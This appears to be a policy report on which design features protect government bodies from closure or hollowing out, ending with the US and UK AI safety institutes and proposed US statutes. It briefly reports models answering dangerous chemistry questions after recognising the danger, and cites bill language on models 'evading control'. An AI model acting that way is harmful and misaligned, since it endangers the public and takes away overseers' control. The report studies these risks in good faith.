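Lewis advises caution about the figure for exemption from reorganisation plans, which is so large because only one exempt agency ended, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The evidence for fixed terms is weak, as it is significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. Lewis estimates that agencies with fixed terms have about a 35% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25% for others.

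Lewis reports that creating an agency by statute raises its chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, which fits his published coefficient. He also reports a gain of 20 to 30 points at fifty years, but that coefficient implies a gap of at most 14 points at any age, so the fifteen-year figure is safer to use.

A board on its own halved an agency's expected lifetime, which is surprising because legislators often choose a board to protect an agency. Adding fixed terms did not quite make up for this, but an agency with a board, fixed terms and a party-balance rule had an expected lifetime about two and a half times that of an agency with none of the three.

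Lewis argues that insulated agencies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end them. He had no measure of agencies' policies and assumed this link without testing it. Congress may also insulate the agencies it already values most, and those might have lasted anyway. Lewis partly accounted for this by controlling for an agency's type of work and for whether government was divided when it was created, and his results held. But he could not measure how strongly an agency's clients supported it, which may matter as much as any provision in its founding law.

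These protections are also meant to guard against presidents. Lewis lists OTA among the agencies outside White House budget review. Being outside that review is one of the most protective features in his model, but it did not protect OTA from Congress.

### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

Two studies have followed agencies in Britain. *The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) examined executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies carry out a department's work under their own chief executives. The study found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when an agency attracted a lot of media attention.

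Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. James and colleagues did find that agencies less dependent on annual government funding were somewhat less likely to close. That fits the history of Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation, which had its own money and outlasted a government that wanted to close it.

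Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, covered a wider range of bodies, 723 arm's-length agencies between 1985 and 2008. They found that a change of governing party did not affect the risk of closure. Both results can be true because British prime ministers reshuffle their cabinets often, so an agency can lose the minister who founded it without a change of party. The studies also cover different kinds of agency, and executive agencies are especially close to ministers.

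Bodies with greater formal independence from ministers also lasted longer. So did regulators that a government had set up to make its promises credible, for example by assuring investors that ministers would not change the rules at will. A body that only warns about a rare danger may not offer a government that benefit.

Heavily indebted British governments closed more agencies, whereas deficits seemed to protect American ones. Debt and deficits are different measures, and a British government with a majority does not have to buy legislators' consent as Carpenter and Lewis describe. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to apply the American budget result to Britain.

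### What the counts leave out

All these figures cover only the end of an organisation, so they miss many of the ways a body can lose its mandate. An agency that keeps its name and location but receives a new mission is counted as surviving. Lewis acknowledges that the share of American agencies that ended would have been higher if he had also counted those whose missions changed beyond recognition.

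Carpenter and Lewis also decided not to count agencies as closed when budget cuts had made them ineffective. They argued that such cases are rare, often lead to formal closure, and probably follow the same pattern as closures. That may be true of large agencies, but the case histories give reason for doubt. Australia's Climate Change Authority lost most of its staff and later recovered, so it would count as alive throughout. The White House pandemic office had no staff in the summer of 2025, but it would also count as alive then if the official manual still listed it.

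The American data also leave out the smallest units. Lewis's list would exclude all the White House health directorates that presidents closed or merged between 2001 and 2018, as well as advisory bodies such as the Cyber Safety Review Board. The hazard for such units may well be higher than 3.8%, but these studies do not measure it.

The data do not clearly show that small agencies are in more danger than large ones. Lewis used a separate line in the federal budget as a rough sign of size, and it made no significant difference to survival. Neither did the size of an agency's first budget. Both tests exclude the very smallest offices, so they cannot rule out a higher risk for a team of ten.

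None of the studies estimates a separate rate for risk-focused bodies. Voters' indifference to prevention suggests that such bodies might close more often than average, but a disaster can bring them sudden support. The general rates can serve as a starting point, though adjusting them for a body's purpose requires judgement.

The data are also old. The American agency series ends in 1997 and the most recent British one in 2012, so both predate the American closures and staff cuts of 2025 and 2026.

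## Which design features protected a mandate

Statistics on agency closures leave out the bodies that stay open with nothing to do, so the case histories are a better guide to what kept a body working. The table shows each body's design and what remained of the body at its lowest point under a government that opposed it or had other priorities.

| Body and period | Legal basis | Source of money | Location | Leadership rules | Powers | Organised supporters | What remained |
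|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1995 | Act of 1972 | Annual vote | Congress | Bipartisan board; director's term of up to six years | Advice | Some senior members, scientists | Law kept; money and staff gone; function mostly lost |
| FEMA, 2003–05 | Act of 2002 | Annual vote | Homeland Security | Senate confirmation | Aid and grants | States, local governments | Law kept; money and staff reduced; preparedness lost |
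| FEMA, 2025–26 | Acts of 2002 and 2006 | Annual vote | Homeland Security | Senate confirmation; qualification rule | Aid and grants | States, local governments, unions | Law kept; money delayed; staff reduced; most functions kept |
| White House health directorates, 2001–25 | President's decision | White House budget, staff on loan | National Security Council | None | Coordination | Health experts | No law; separate money and staff gone; function scattered |
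| OPPR, 2025–26 | Act of 2022 | Annual vote | Executive Office of the President | No Senate confirmation | Coordination, reports | Health experts | Law kept; money unclear; staff gone; function scattered or lost |
| Chemical Safety Board, 2017–26 | Act of 1990 | Annual vote, own budget line | Independent | Five fixed-term members; Senate confirmation | Investigation, recommendations | Workers, safety researchers, some industry | Law, money, staff and function kept; three of five seats empty |
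| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2025 | Presidential order | No budget line | Homeland Security | Part-time members the department could dismiss | Investigation, recommendations | Few | No statute or separate money; members gone; function stopped |
| Climate Commission, 2013 | Ministers' decision | Department's budget | Environment portfolio | None | Public information | Public donors | Law, money and staff gone; function continued in a charity |
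| Climate Change Authority, 2013–22 | Act of 2011 | Annual vote | Separate agency | Ministers chose the members | Advice, reviews | Labor and Green senators | Law kept; money and staff cut heavily; function reduced |
| CEFC, 2013–22 | Act of 2012 | Instalments fixed by law, plus returns | Separate corporation | Board; ministers set its investment mandate | Lending | Borrowers, environmental groups | Law, money, staff and function kept; purpose widened |
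| Israel's commission, 2006 | Act of 2001 | Knesset budget | Parliament | One five-year term | Information, delay | Few | Law later repealed; money, staff and function gone |
| Hungary's ombudsman, 2012 | Act of 2007 | Annual vote | Parliament | Elected by parliament for a fixed term | Investigation, court action | Environmental groups | Separate office gone; a deputy continued with weaker powers |

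The column on supporters is the least reliable, because it is easy to name a body's supporters once you know it survived. OTA had respected defenders in both parties. If five more senators had voted to keep its work going, people would probably cite that bipartisan support as the reason it survived.

### Founding statutes

None of the bodies without a founding statute kept working as a separate unit, and officials did not need a vote in the legislature to end or empty them. Six of the eight bodies with a statute still existed in law after their opponents had acted against them. The other two were in Israel and Hungary, where a single-chamber parliament could change its own laws.

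A statute did much less to protect a body's work. Only FEMA, the Chemical Safety Board and the CEFC kept most of their work under a hostile government. Australia's Climate Change Authority and Hungary's deputy ombudsman kept some, while OTA, OPPR and the Israeli commission lost nearly everything. Something similar happened in 2025 to the Institute of Museum and Library Services, a larger American agency unrelated to risk. GAO found that, after an executive order to reduce its operations, the institute stopped performing its functions and withheld the money Congress had provided for them.

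The cases only partly support the idea that a statute makes it easier to revive an agency. With a statute in place, a legislature can fund an old body without passing a new founding law, as Congress did for the Administrative Conference in 2009. A statute helps a president much less. Biden restored the National Security Council's health directorate by order on his first day, whereas the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy opened seven months after Congress passed its founding act. The Office of Technology Assessment's statute has stayed in force for the 31 years since the office closed, but its supporters still haven't found the votes to fund it.

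### Money outside the annual vote

The CEFC is the only body in the table whose funding did not depend on an annual vote, and it survived in the best condition. The Climate Change Authority, which the same government wanted to abolish, relied on annual funding and lost most of its staff. James and colleagues' British results are consistent with this pattern.

One success is weak evidence, though, and the CEFC also had borrowers and made a profit, which may have helped it survive. Its independent funding protected its staff and lending but not its mandate.

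A separate line in the annual budget is a weaker version of the same protection. The Chemical Safety Board had one and the cyber board did not. But OTA also had its own line, which made it easy to find and cut. Lewis found no significant benefit from having one.

### A place outside a larger department

FEMA's years in the Department of Homeland Security are the best argument for keeping an agency independent of a larger department. The department took away FEMA's preparedness work before Katrina and tried to halve FEMA's staff twenty years later. It also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Chemical Safety Board, which belongs to no department, could take its case directly to Congress.

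The evidence against placing an agency outside a department is almost as strong as the evidence for it. The museum agency, OTA and the Climate Commission's sister authority were all outside any department, but this did not protect their staff or their work. FEMA was an independent agency when it performed badly after Hurricane Andrew, while the Coast Guard was part of Homeland Security when it performed well after Katrina.

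Independence seems to matter mainly because it makes cuts visible. A department can move money or posts out of a small unit without telling anyone outside, but a president who wants to close an independent agency usually has to say so in the budget. Closeness to the president doesn't offer the same protection. OPPR was very close to the president, and he could empty it of staff without announcing anything.

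### Boards, terms and qualification rules

OTA's evenly balanced board won it two of its best Republican defenders, but the House stopped appointing members to the board in 1995. OTA is one case, and Lewis found more broadly that a party-balance rule roughly tripled an agency's expected lifetime. Such rules usually cap the number of seats one party may hold but do not oblige a president to fill the others.

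Fixed terms have a similar weakness. They can protect the person in a post, but once the terms expire, opponents can leave a body without leaders by not appointing successors. The Israeli commission closed that way in 2006. The Chemical Safety Board faces the same danger in early 2027, when its two remaining members' terms run out. A rule that lets members serve until they are replaced would remove most of the danger at no cost.

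FEMA is the only real test of qualification rules among these cases. Its rule seems to have worked for permanent appointments until 2025, but it did not bind temporary heads. Leadership rules of all kinds protect the quality and independence of the people in charge, as long as someone appoints them.

### Clauses that forbid stripping a body

In 2005 the secretary of homeland security moved FEMA's remaining preparedness work out of the agency on his own authority. Congress banned such transfers the next year, and the department later tried to weaken FEMA through staffing instead.

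The department stopped FEMA from renewing the temporary contracts of thousands of on-call disaster workers. Judge Susan Illston ruled in September 2026 that this broke the 2006 law and found no evidence of "reasoned decision-making", according to TimesLIVE's *US judge rules that Trump plan to halve Fema workforce violated law* (2026). In June she had refused to block the job cuts because FEMA seemed to have backed away from them. By September she was less sure, because the agency was projecting 11,383 employees for the coming year, about half the previous level. Officials had deleted messages about the cuts from their personal phones, and Illston said she would presume the messages were unfavorable to the government.

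The clause worked in court, but slowly. Unions and nonprofit groups had challenged the FEMA cuts in January (Federal News Network, 2026). About 17% of FEMA's workforce had already left in fiscal 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, although the agency hired about 2,900 people that year.

A precise clause is easier to enforce than a general one. Illston had to decide what counted as a "substantial" reduction, whereas Judge Richard Stearns, in the case over FEMA's BRIC mitigation grants, could rely on a minimum sum that the law required FEMA to provide each year for disaster prevention. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that he found it unlawful for the agency to refuse to provide that sum and to divert the programme's money to disaster relief.

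### A wide circle of users

All three bodies that kept most of their work had users outside the national government who would lose something specific if that work stopped. States and towns wanted FEMA's money, communities wanted to know why a plant had exploded, and businesses wanted the CEFC's loans. OTA's users were congressional committees whose chairmen changed, and few individual members of Congress relied on it.

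Users can help protect a mandate because legislators listen to them and some can sue. In November 2025 a group of states sued over interference with federal grants for emergency management and homeland security. They won judgment seven weeks later, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Emergency / Homeland Security Funding*, and the government appealed in February 2026. Winning once may not be enough. In a separate case in Rhode Island, 20 states had persuaded a judge to stop the administration from making emergency funds conditional on help with immigration enforcement. *States Win 2nd Bid To Block New FEMA Immigration Terms* (Woolston, 2026) reports that in November the states had to ask the court a second time to enforce that order.

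OPPR had no such users. Popularity without a legal right did little to protect the Climate Commission. Its donors could continue its work only after the government had ended it.

Users defend the parts of a body that serve them, so relying on their support can leave its other work exposed. States have fought for FEMA's grants, and voters reward disaster relief. The offices that an internal FEMA memo proposed closing in October 2026 worked on strategy, analysis and resilience, which few people outside the agency use directly. A risk-focused body could keep its users happy for years while its work on rare disasters declines.

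### Public reports and binding powers

Regular publications did not protect a body from closure. OTA published heavily until its last day, and the cyber board's report on Microsoft was less than a year old when the department dismissed its members. Reports do win a body some allies, and the Chemical Safety Board's investigations are the reason anyone lobbies for it. Regular reports also make it easier to see when a body has been hollowed out, especially if the law sets a date for them. Australia's Climate Change Authority, for example, must publish advice every year, so parliament will know if it fails to.

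The evidence that binding powers protect a mandate comes mostly from the CEFC, which had a legal duty to invest and so had grounds to refuse when the treasurer asked it to stop. The main counterexample is the Israeli commission, which had the power to delay bills. Hungary's ombudsman had the power to go to court but lost it in the merger.

### Support or statute?

Legislators rarely pass a founding law for a body that lacks support, so well-supported bodies may be more likely both to get a statute and to survive. If so, the statute would be a sign of their support and not the cause of their survival. Lewis found that American agencies with a statute were about half as likely to end as those without one, but he could not measure how strongly each agency's clients supported it. His figure therefore probably overstates how much a statute protects an agency.

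The objection is weaker for legal existence, because the documents show who had the power to close each body. The Australian government ended the Climate Commission with a telephone call, but it could not end the other two climate bodies, the authority and the CEFC, because the Senate refused. Labor may well have given statutes to the bodies it cared about most, but the commission, which had no statute, was popular enough to raise almost A$1 million in three days. Support in the Senate also mattered, but the founding acts gave the senators who liked the authority and the CEFC a vote on their future, which they did not have for the commission.

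A statute's effect on staff and function is harder to separate from the effect of political support. The best comparison is between two White House offices, the health directorate that Biden had restored by order and the pandemic office (OPPR) that Congress had created by law. They dealt with the same subject under the same president, and both were empty by July 2025, so the statute made no visible difference to staffing. OPPR is a fair example of a statutory office without much support, because it had passed Congress as one part of a huge spending law and had hardly any organised users. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was another by 1995, since most of the members of Congress who had wanted it in 1972 had left.

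A court revived FEMA's BRIC mitigation programme, while its other mitigation programme, Project Impact, stayed closed. BRIC had its own statute, which gave the states grounds to sue, and Project Impact had none. But the states also had far more reason to fight for BRIC, because its cancellation halted about $3.6 billion in projects, while Project Impact had cost about $25 million a year.

The two accident-investigation boards are less help, because they differed in too many other ways.

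The cases mostly support the idea that statutes protect a body's legal existence while money, staff and users protect its work. The Climate Change Authority is an exception because it kept publishing with few outside users, little money and at one point only five employees. Its act protected a small staff, who continued a reduced version of the work until a friendlier government arrived. OTA's act could not do the same because OTA had no staff.

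### Removing leaders after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In the United States, several of these protections are weaker than when Congress wrote them. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, in a case that began when Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats in March 2025. The ruling probably applies to dozens of similar agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It also weakens party-balance rules, because a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

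The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) depends on what an agency does. Under the ruling, writing rules that bind private companies, deciding cases against them and suing them in court all count as executive power, and officials who do these things must answer to the president. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier case had treated as helping Congress make laws, but declined to say where executive power ends.

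Members of an accident investigation body therefore have a stronger claim to protection from removal than members of a regulator do. The Chemical Safety Board's founding law lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a court might still uphold that limit. This gives Congress a reason to keep a new investigative body's powers weak, since its members could lose their protection if it had the power to give companies orders. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on the central bank's distinct history, which no risk-focused body shares.

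An agency normally survives the loss of its removal protection. When the Court strikes down a limit on removal, it has generally left the rest of the founding law in force. A footnote in *Slaughter* describes that approach without applying it to any particular agency.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with quorum rules, which stop a board from acting when too few members are present. The Senate could then restrain an agency by refusing to confirm the president's choices. Quorum rules might suit a powerful regulator, but they would be a poor choice for a body the president wants to silence, because he could stop its work by not nominating anyone.

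*Slaughter* also left open how far the president's removal power extends to lower officials and civil servants, which may matter more to small bodies whose expertise lies in their staff. The administration has claimed a constitutional power to fire career employees despite the civil-service laws. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reports that Judge Jesse Furman rejected this claim in October 2026, warning that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. Furman is a trial judge, so higher courts may reverse his ruling.

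### Mass layoffs, one agency at a time

In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to prepare large staff cuts. In May Judge Illston blocked the plans at 22 agencies. CBS News quotes her reasoning that Congress creates agencies, funds them and gives them duties, so a president cannot reorganise them on a large scale without Congress. SCOTUSblog reports that the Supreme Court put her order on hold on 8 July. The Court thought the president's general instruction was probably lawful but expressed no view on any agency's own plan, according to Columbia Scanner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to resume mass layoffs* (2025).

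Since then, opponents have had more success challenging individual plans, and their chances have depended on what Congress wrote in specific laws. Kalmbacher reports that Illston's FEMA ruling came from the same lawsuit as her earlier order but rested on two specific laws, the Post-Katrina Act and the spending law that had ended a recent shutdown. In October 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria stopped the Department of Agriculture from closing offices and moving thousands of employees. Raw Story's *Judge slams brakes on Trump’s ‘unlawful’ plan to uproot thousands* (2026) reports that he thought the plan probably flouted Congress's authority.

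Congress can also temporarily ban layoffs in a spending law, as it did in the November 2025 law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. The following month, Judge Illston relied on that ban to reverse the dismissal of at least 500 employees at five agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge* (2025). The unions and the administration later reached a settlement in principle (Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*).

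Recent recruits are in a weaker position, which is a particular problem for new bodies because most of their staff are new. In early 2025, the government dismissed about 25,000 employees who were still on probation. A court found that it had wrongly dismissed them, but in August 2026 government lawyers were still arguing on appeal that those workers were "simply out of luck" (Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*).

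None of these rulings would help OPPR much. Most of its staff were on loan and went back to their own agencies, so there was no layoff plan for a court to stop.

### Withheld money

Winning an appropriation used to settle most of the argument over a small agency's budget for the year, but the agency is now less certain to receive the money. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 because President Nixon kept refusing to spend money on programmes he disliked. Under the Act, a president who asks Congress to cancel funds can freeze them for 45 days while it decides, but must release them if it does nothing. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that a president who asks late enough in the fiscal year can keep the funds frozen until they expire at the end of it, which cancels them without Congress's approval.

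Trump used this manoeuvre, known as a pocket rescission, on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to stop him. According to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, his authority over foreign affairs was a major factor in that decision, so a case about domestic spending could end differently. The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, a critical account, stresses that the court also thought the groups suing probably had no right to force the spending. If that reasoning applies to domestic spending too, even a body with many users might have none who can sue for its budget.

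The domestic test came on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, when Trump froze about $810 million in 11 accounts. Four days later, GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that he could not hold the money past its expiry date. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, also called the move illegal. But Republican leaders had already rejected proposals to prevent a repeat, and the Supreme Court had not ruled directly on whether the manoeuvre is lawful, as Higher Ed Dive's *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback* noted that week.

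A GAO finding does not by itself force an agency to release funds. In 2025 GAO found that FEMA had violated the Act by withholding money for two programmes that provide food, shelter and services. Hoptown Chronicle's *Watchdog agency says Trump violated law for sixth time* counted this as the sixth such finding against the administration that year. The Act lets GAO's head sue for the release of funds, but a spokesperson told MeriTalk that a lawsuit was a "last resort".

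A pocket rescission can only take money that is still unspent near the end of the fiscal year, so an agency that spends most of its budget on salaries has less to lose than one that awards grants in September. Funds that remain available for several years are also safer until their last year. Neither salary-heavy spending nor multi-year funding protects an agency if the budget office starts withholding its money months earlier, as Collins accused the White House of doing in 2026.

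## The US and UK AI institutes compared with the precedents

The American and British governments each have a small unit that tests advanced AI systems for serious dangers, such as whether they can help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Neither unit has a founding statute, fixed terms for its leaders or funding outside the annual budget. A minister who disliked either could close it about as quickly as Australia closed its Climate Commission. Yet both have survived a change of governing party. As of December 2026, the British institute is in much better condition than the American centre, although it has no more legal protection.

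### The American centre under three names

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and within days the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute. The department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency known mainly for measurement and technical standards. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute belonged to the department, which kept it open.

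That June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, administration officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, who instead saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group wanted the centre to survive and so had reason to welcome the change, but the centre did keep testing models, and later that year it published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese system, with the leading American ones.

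The US institute, CAISI, lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to his former employer, the AI company Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report from November.

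The centre also became less transparent. In May the department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why.

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on AI safety.)

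Transformer concludes that the centre "isn't under threat" but has lost influence. Its best evidence is how the administration came to impose export controls on two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to shape the decision, and the test results seem to have had little influence on it. The safety documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their recent models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the American centre. That comparison is imperfect, because the centre may have passed findings to the companies privately.

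Some of the technical work continued. On 28 October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre, about knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the questions on roughly 30 leading models. The models answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, so at least one project aimed at severe harm outlasted the changes of name and director. Scale published this work at a time when the centre was not publishing its own assessments.

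In the terms used for the earlier cases, the US AI centre has been reoriented and partly hollowed out. It has lost its permanent leadership and publishes much less than it did, but it still has experienced staff who test models.

### Would supervision by the White House help?

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By the next day NIST had changed the title of its main page on the subject, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. The centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

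Control of the centre may be changing too. According to a Reuters summary published by CNA on 12 October, the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

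Some people argue, with some justification, that this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Inside NIST, the centre was far removed from the people who decided what to do about Mythos, and a White House official told The Information that it was moved because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. FEMA did well in the 1990s under a director whom the president listened to.

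Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. The fate of the White House pandemic offices suggests another danger, that the next president will remove the team along with the rest of the previous administration's staff. A testing team in the Commerce Department is more likely to escape notice during a handover than one that answers to two presidential advisers.

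Much also depends on what those advisers want. At a House hearing in early 2026, Kratsios said the centre should concentrate on standards, which NIST "is really good at". He may have changed his mind since Mythos. If he has not, the move would bring the centre closer to the people in power but shift its work away from catastrophic risks.

A move to the White House would not guarantee the centre a say there either. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on the technology. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the force's four leaders, including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, but the head of the centre is not among them.

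### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 general election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks rather than bias or free speech. The institute has also survived Labour's change of prime minister to Andy Burnham.

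The UK's AI Security Institute has a weak legal position. It calls itself a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal existence of its own, and the secretary of state could merge or close it by announcement. It also cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective but warn that the voluntary access its work depends on has been under threat.

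The institute has far more money than its American counterpart. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the institute's budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the institute. Transformer includes the loan and puts the ratio at almost six to one, which implies nearly $90 million. It also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

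The UK institute publishes regularly. One of its recent studies found that the best open models, which anyone can download, now match the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The staff had expected to use that test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

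Ministers also listen to the institute. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter from the institute's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The same day, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He plans to make controlling AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

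Such attention could put the institute at risk. In James and colleagues' study, publicity made British ministers more likely to end a predecessor's executive agency. The institute is not an executive agency, and its founder's political opponents have already kept it once. But when a prime minister relies on it in public, a successor can more easily regard it as that prime minister's project. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. Some of those calls could lead to a regulator that absorbs the institute.

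It is unclear what the opposition parties would do with the UK institute. The Conservatives founded it, so they would find it awkward to call it a waste of money. Reform UK has never been in government, so it has no such tie.

| December 2026 | US AI centre | UK AI institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department's decision; no statute | Directorate of a department; no statute |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a two-year loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |
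| Staff and leadership | Acting director; less than a third of the British staff | Directors in post; more than three times the American staff |
| Function | Testing continues; own assessments unpublished since June | Testing and publication continue; the prime minister cites its advice |

### Three attempts at a statute

Congress has still not formally authorized the American centre, as FedScoop reports in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Members of both parties want to change that. At the hearing where Kratsios spoke, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start a new agency. Kratsios agreed that the centre should have its own law.

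Congress had three main versions before it in 2026. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February. In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte also sponsored a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The table compares their provisions on the centre.

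| | Senate bill | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No sum given | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Main duties | Voluntary best practices; assessments using public or volunteered information | Tests of frontier models for security risks, including cyber, chemical and biological ones | Similar tests, plus licensing the auditors of AI companies |
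| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department |
| Leadership | No separate director | Director appointed by the department, no fixed term | Director appointed by the commerce secretary, no fixed term |
| Publication | Guidelines and tools; aggregated data optional | Guidelines required; test results optional | Guidelines and periodic summaries of audits required |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
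| Ban on cutting functions or staff | None | None | None |

The last row shows the most important gap. None of the three versions gives the centre a clause like the one that protects FEMA from the secretary of homeland security. A commerce secretary could comply with any of them and still transfer most of the experts elsewhere.

All three also do little to protect the leadership. Burns lasted four days, and under either House version the next director would have no more job security than he had. The AI Security and Innovation Act gives the department three months to appoint someone but sets no penalty for missing the deadline. It requires only that the director have "the experience" to do the job, a much vaguer standard than the one for FEMA's head.

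That bill would address the centre's lack of influence by entitling the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office. It would also require an annual report to Congress on the centre's budget and goals, so lawmakers could spot a decline. But the director could keep every test result private, so the administration's halt to publication in June would have been legal under the bill.

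Its list of risks includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but not the loss of human control over an AI system. The director could test for that under a general clause, but an administration that thinks such fears are exaggerated could ignore the risk. The Great American AI Act draft is stronger on this point. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control", and it would require developers to report a loss of control within 15 days of discovering it.

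The draft's most unusual protection is that the centre could charge fees to auditors and the largest AI developers, and spend the income without waiting for a yearly vote. Australia's Clean Energy Finance Corporation had a similar advantage. The fees would make the centre partly dependent on the companies it assesses, but developers would need licensed auditors, so someone would notice at once if the licensing office stopped work.

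The draft would undermine this protection by expiring after three years. If it had become law in December 2026, it would have lapsed in December 2029, during the next president's first year, so an opponent would not have had to repeal it. The five-year bill would have lasted until December 2031. After either law expired, the commerce secretary could keep the centre open without a statute, as now, but would not have to.

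### The bills after the midterm elections

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act in late June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the funding to $100 million and another to lift the limit of 15 specialists hired outside the normal pay rules. Transformer reports that a House procedure capped the amount the bill could authorise at $20 million.

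Trahan and Obernolte had by then divided their draft among several committees. Its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with members of both parties in July. The act would require independent audits and incident reports, among other things, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had not voted on any part of the package. Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a vote in December.

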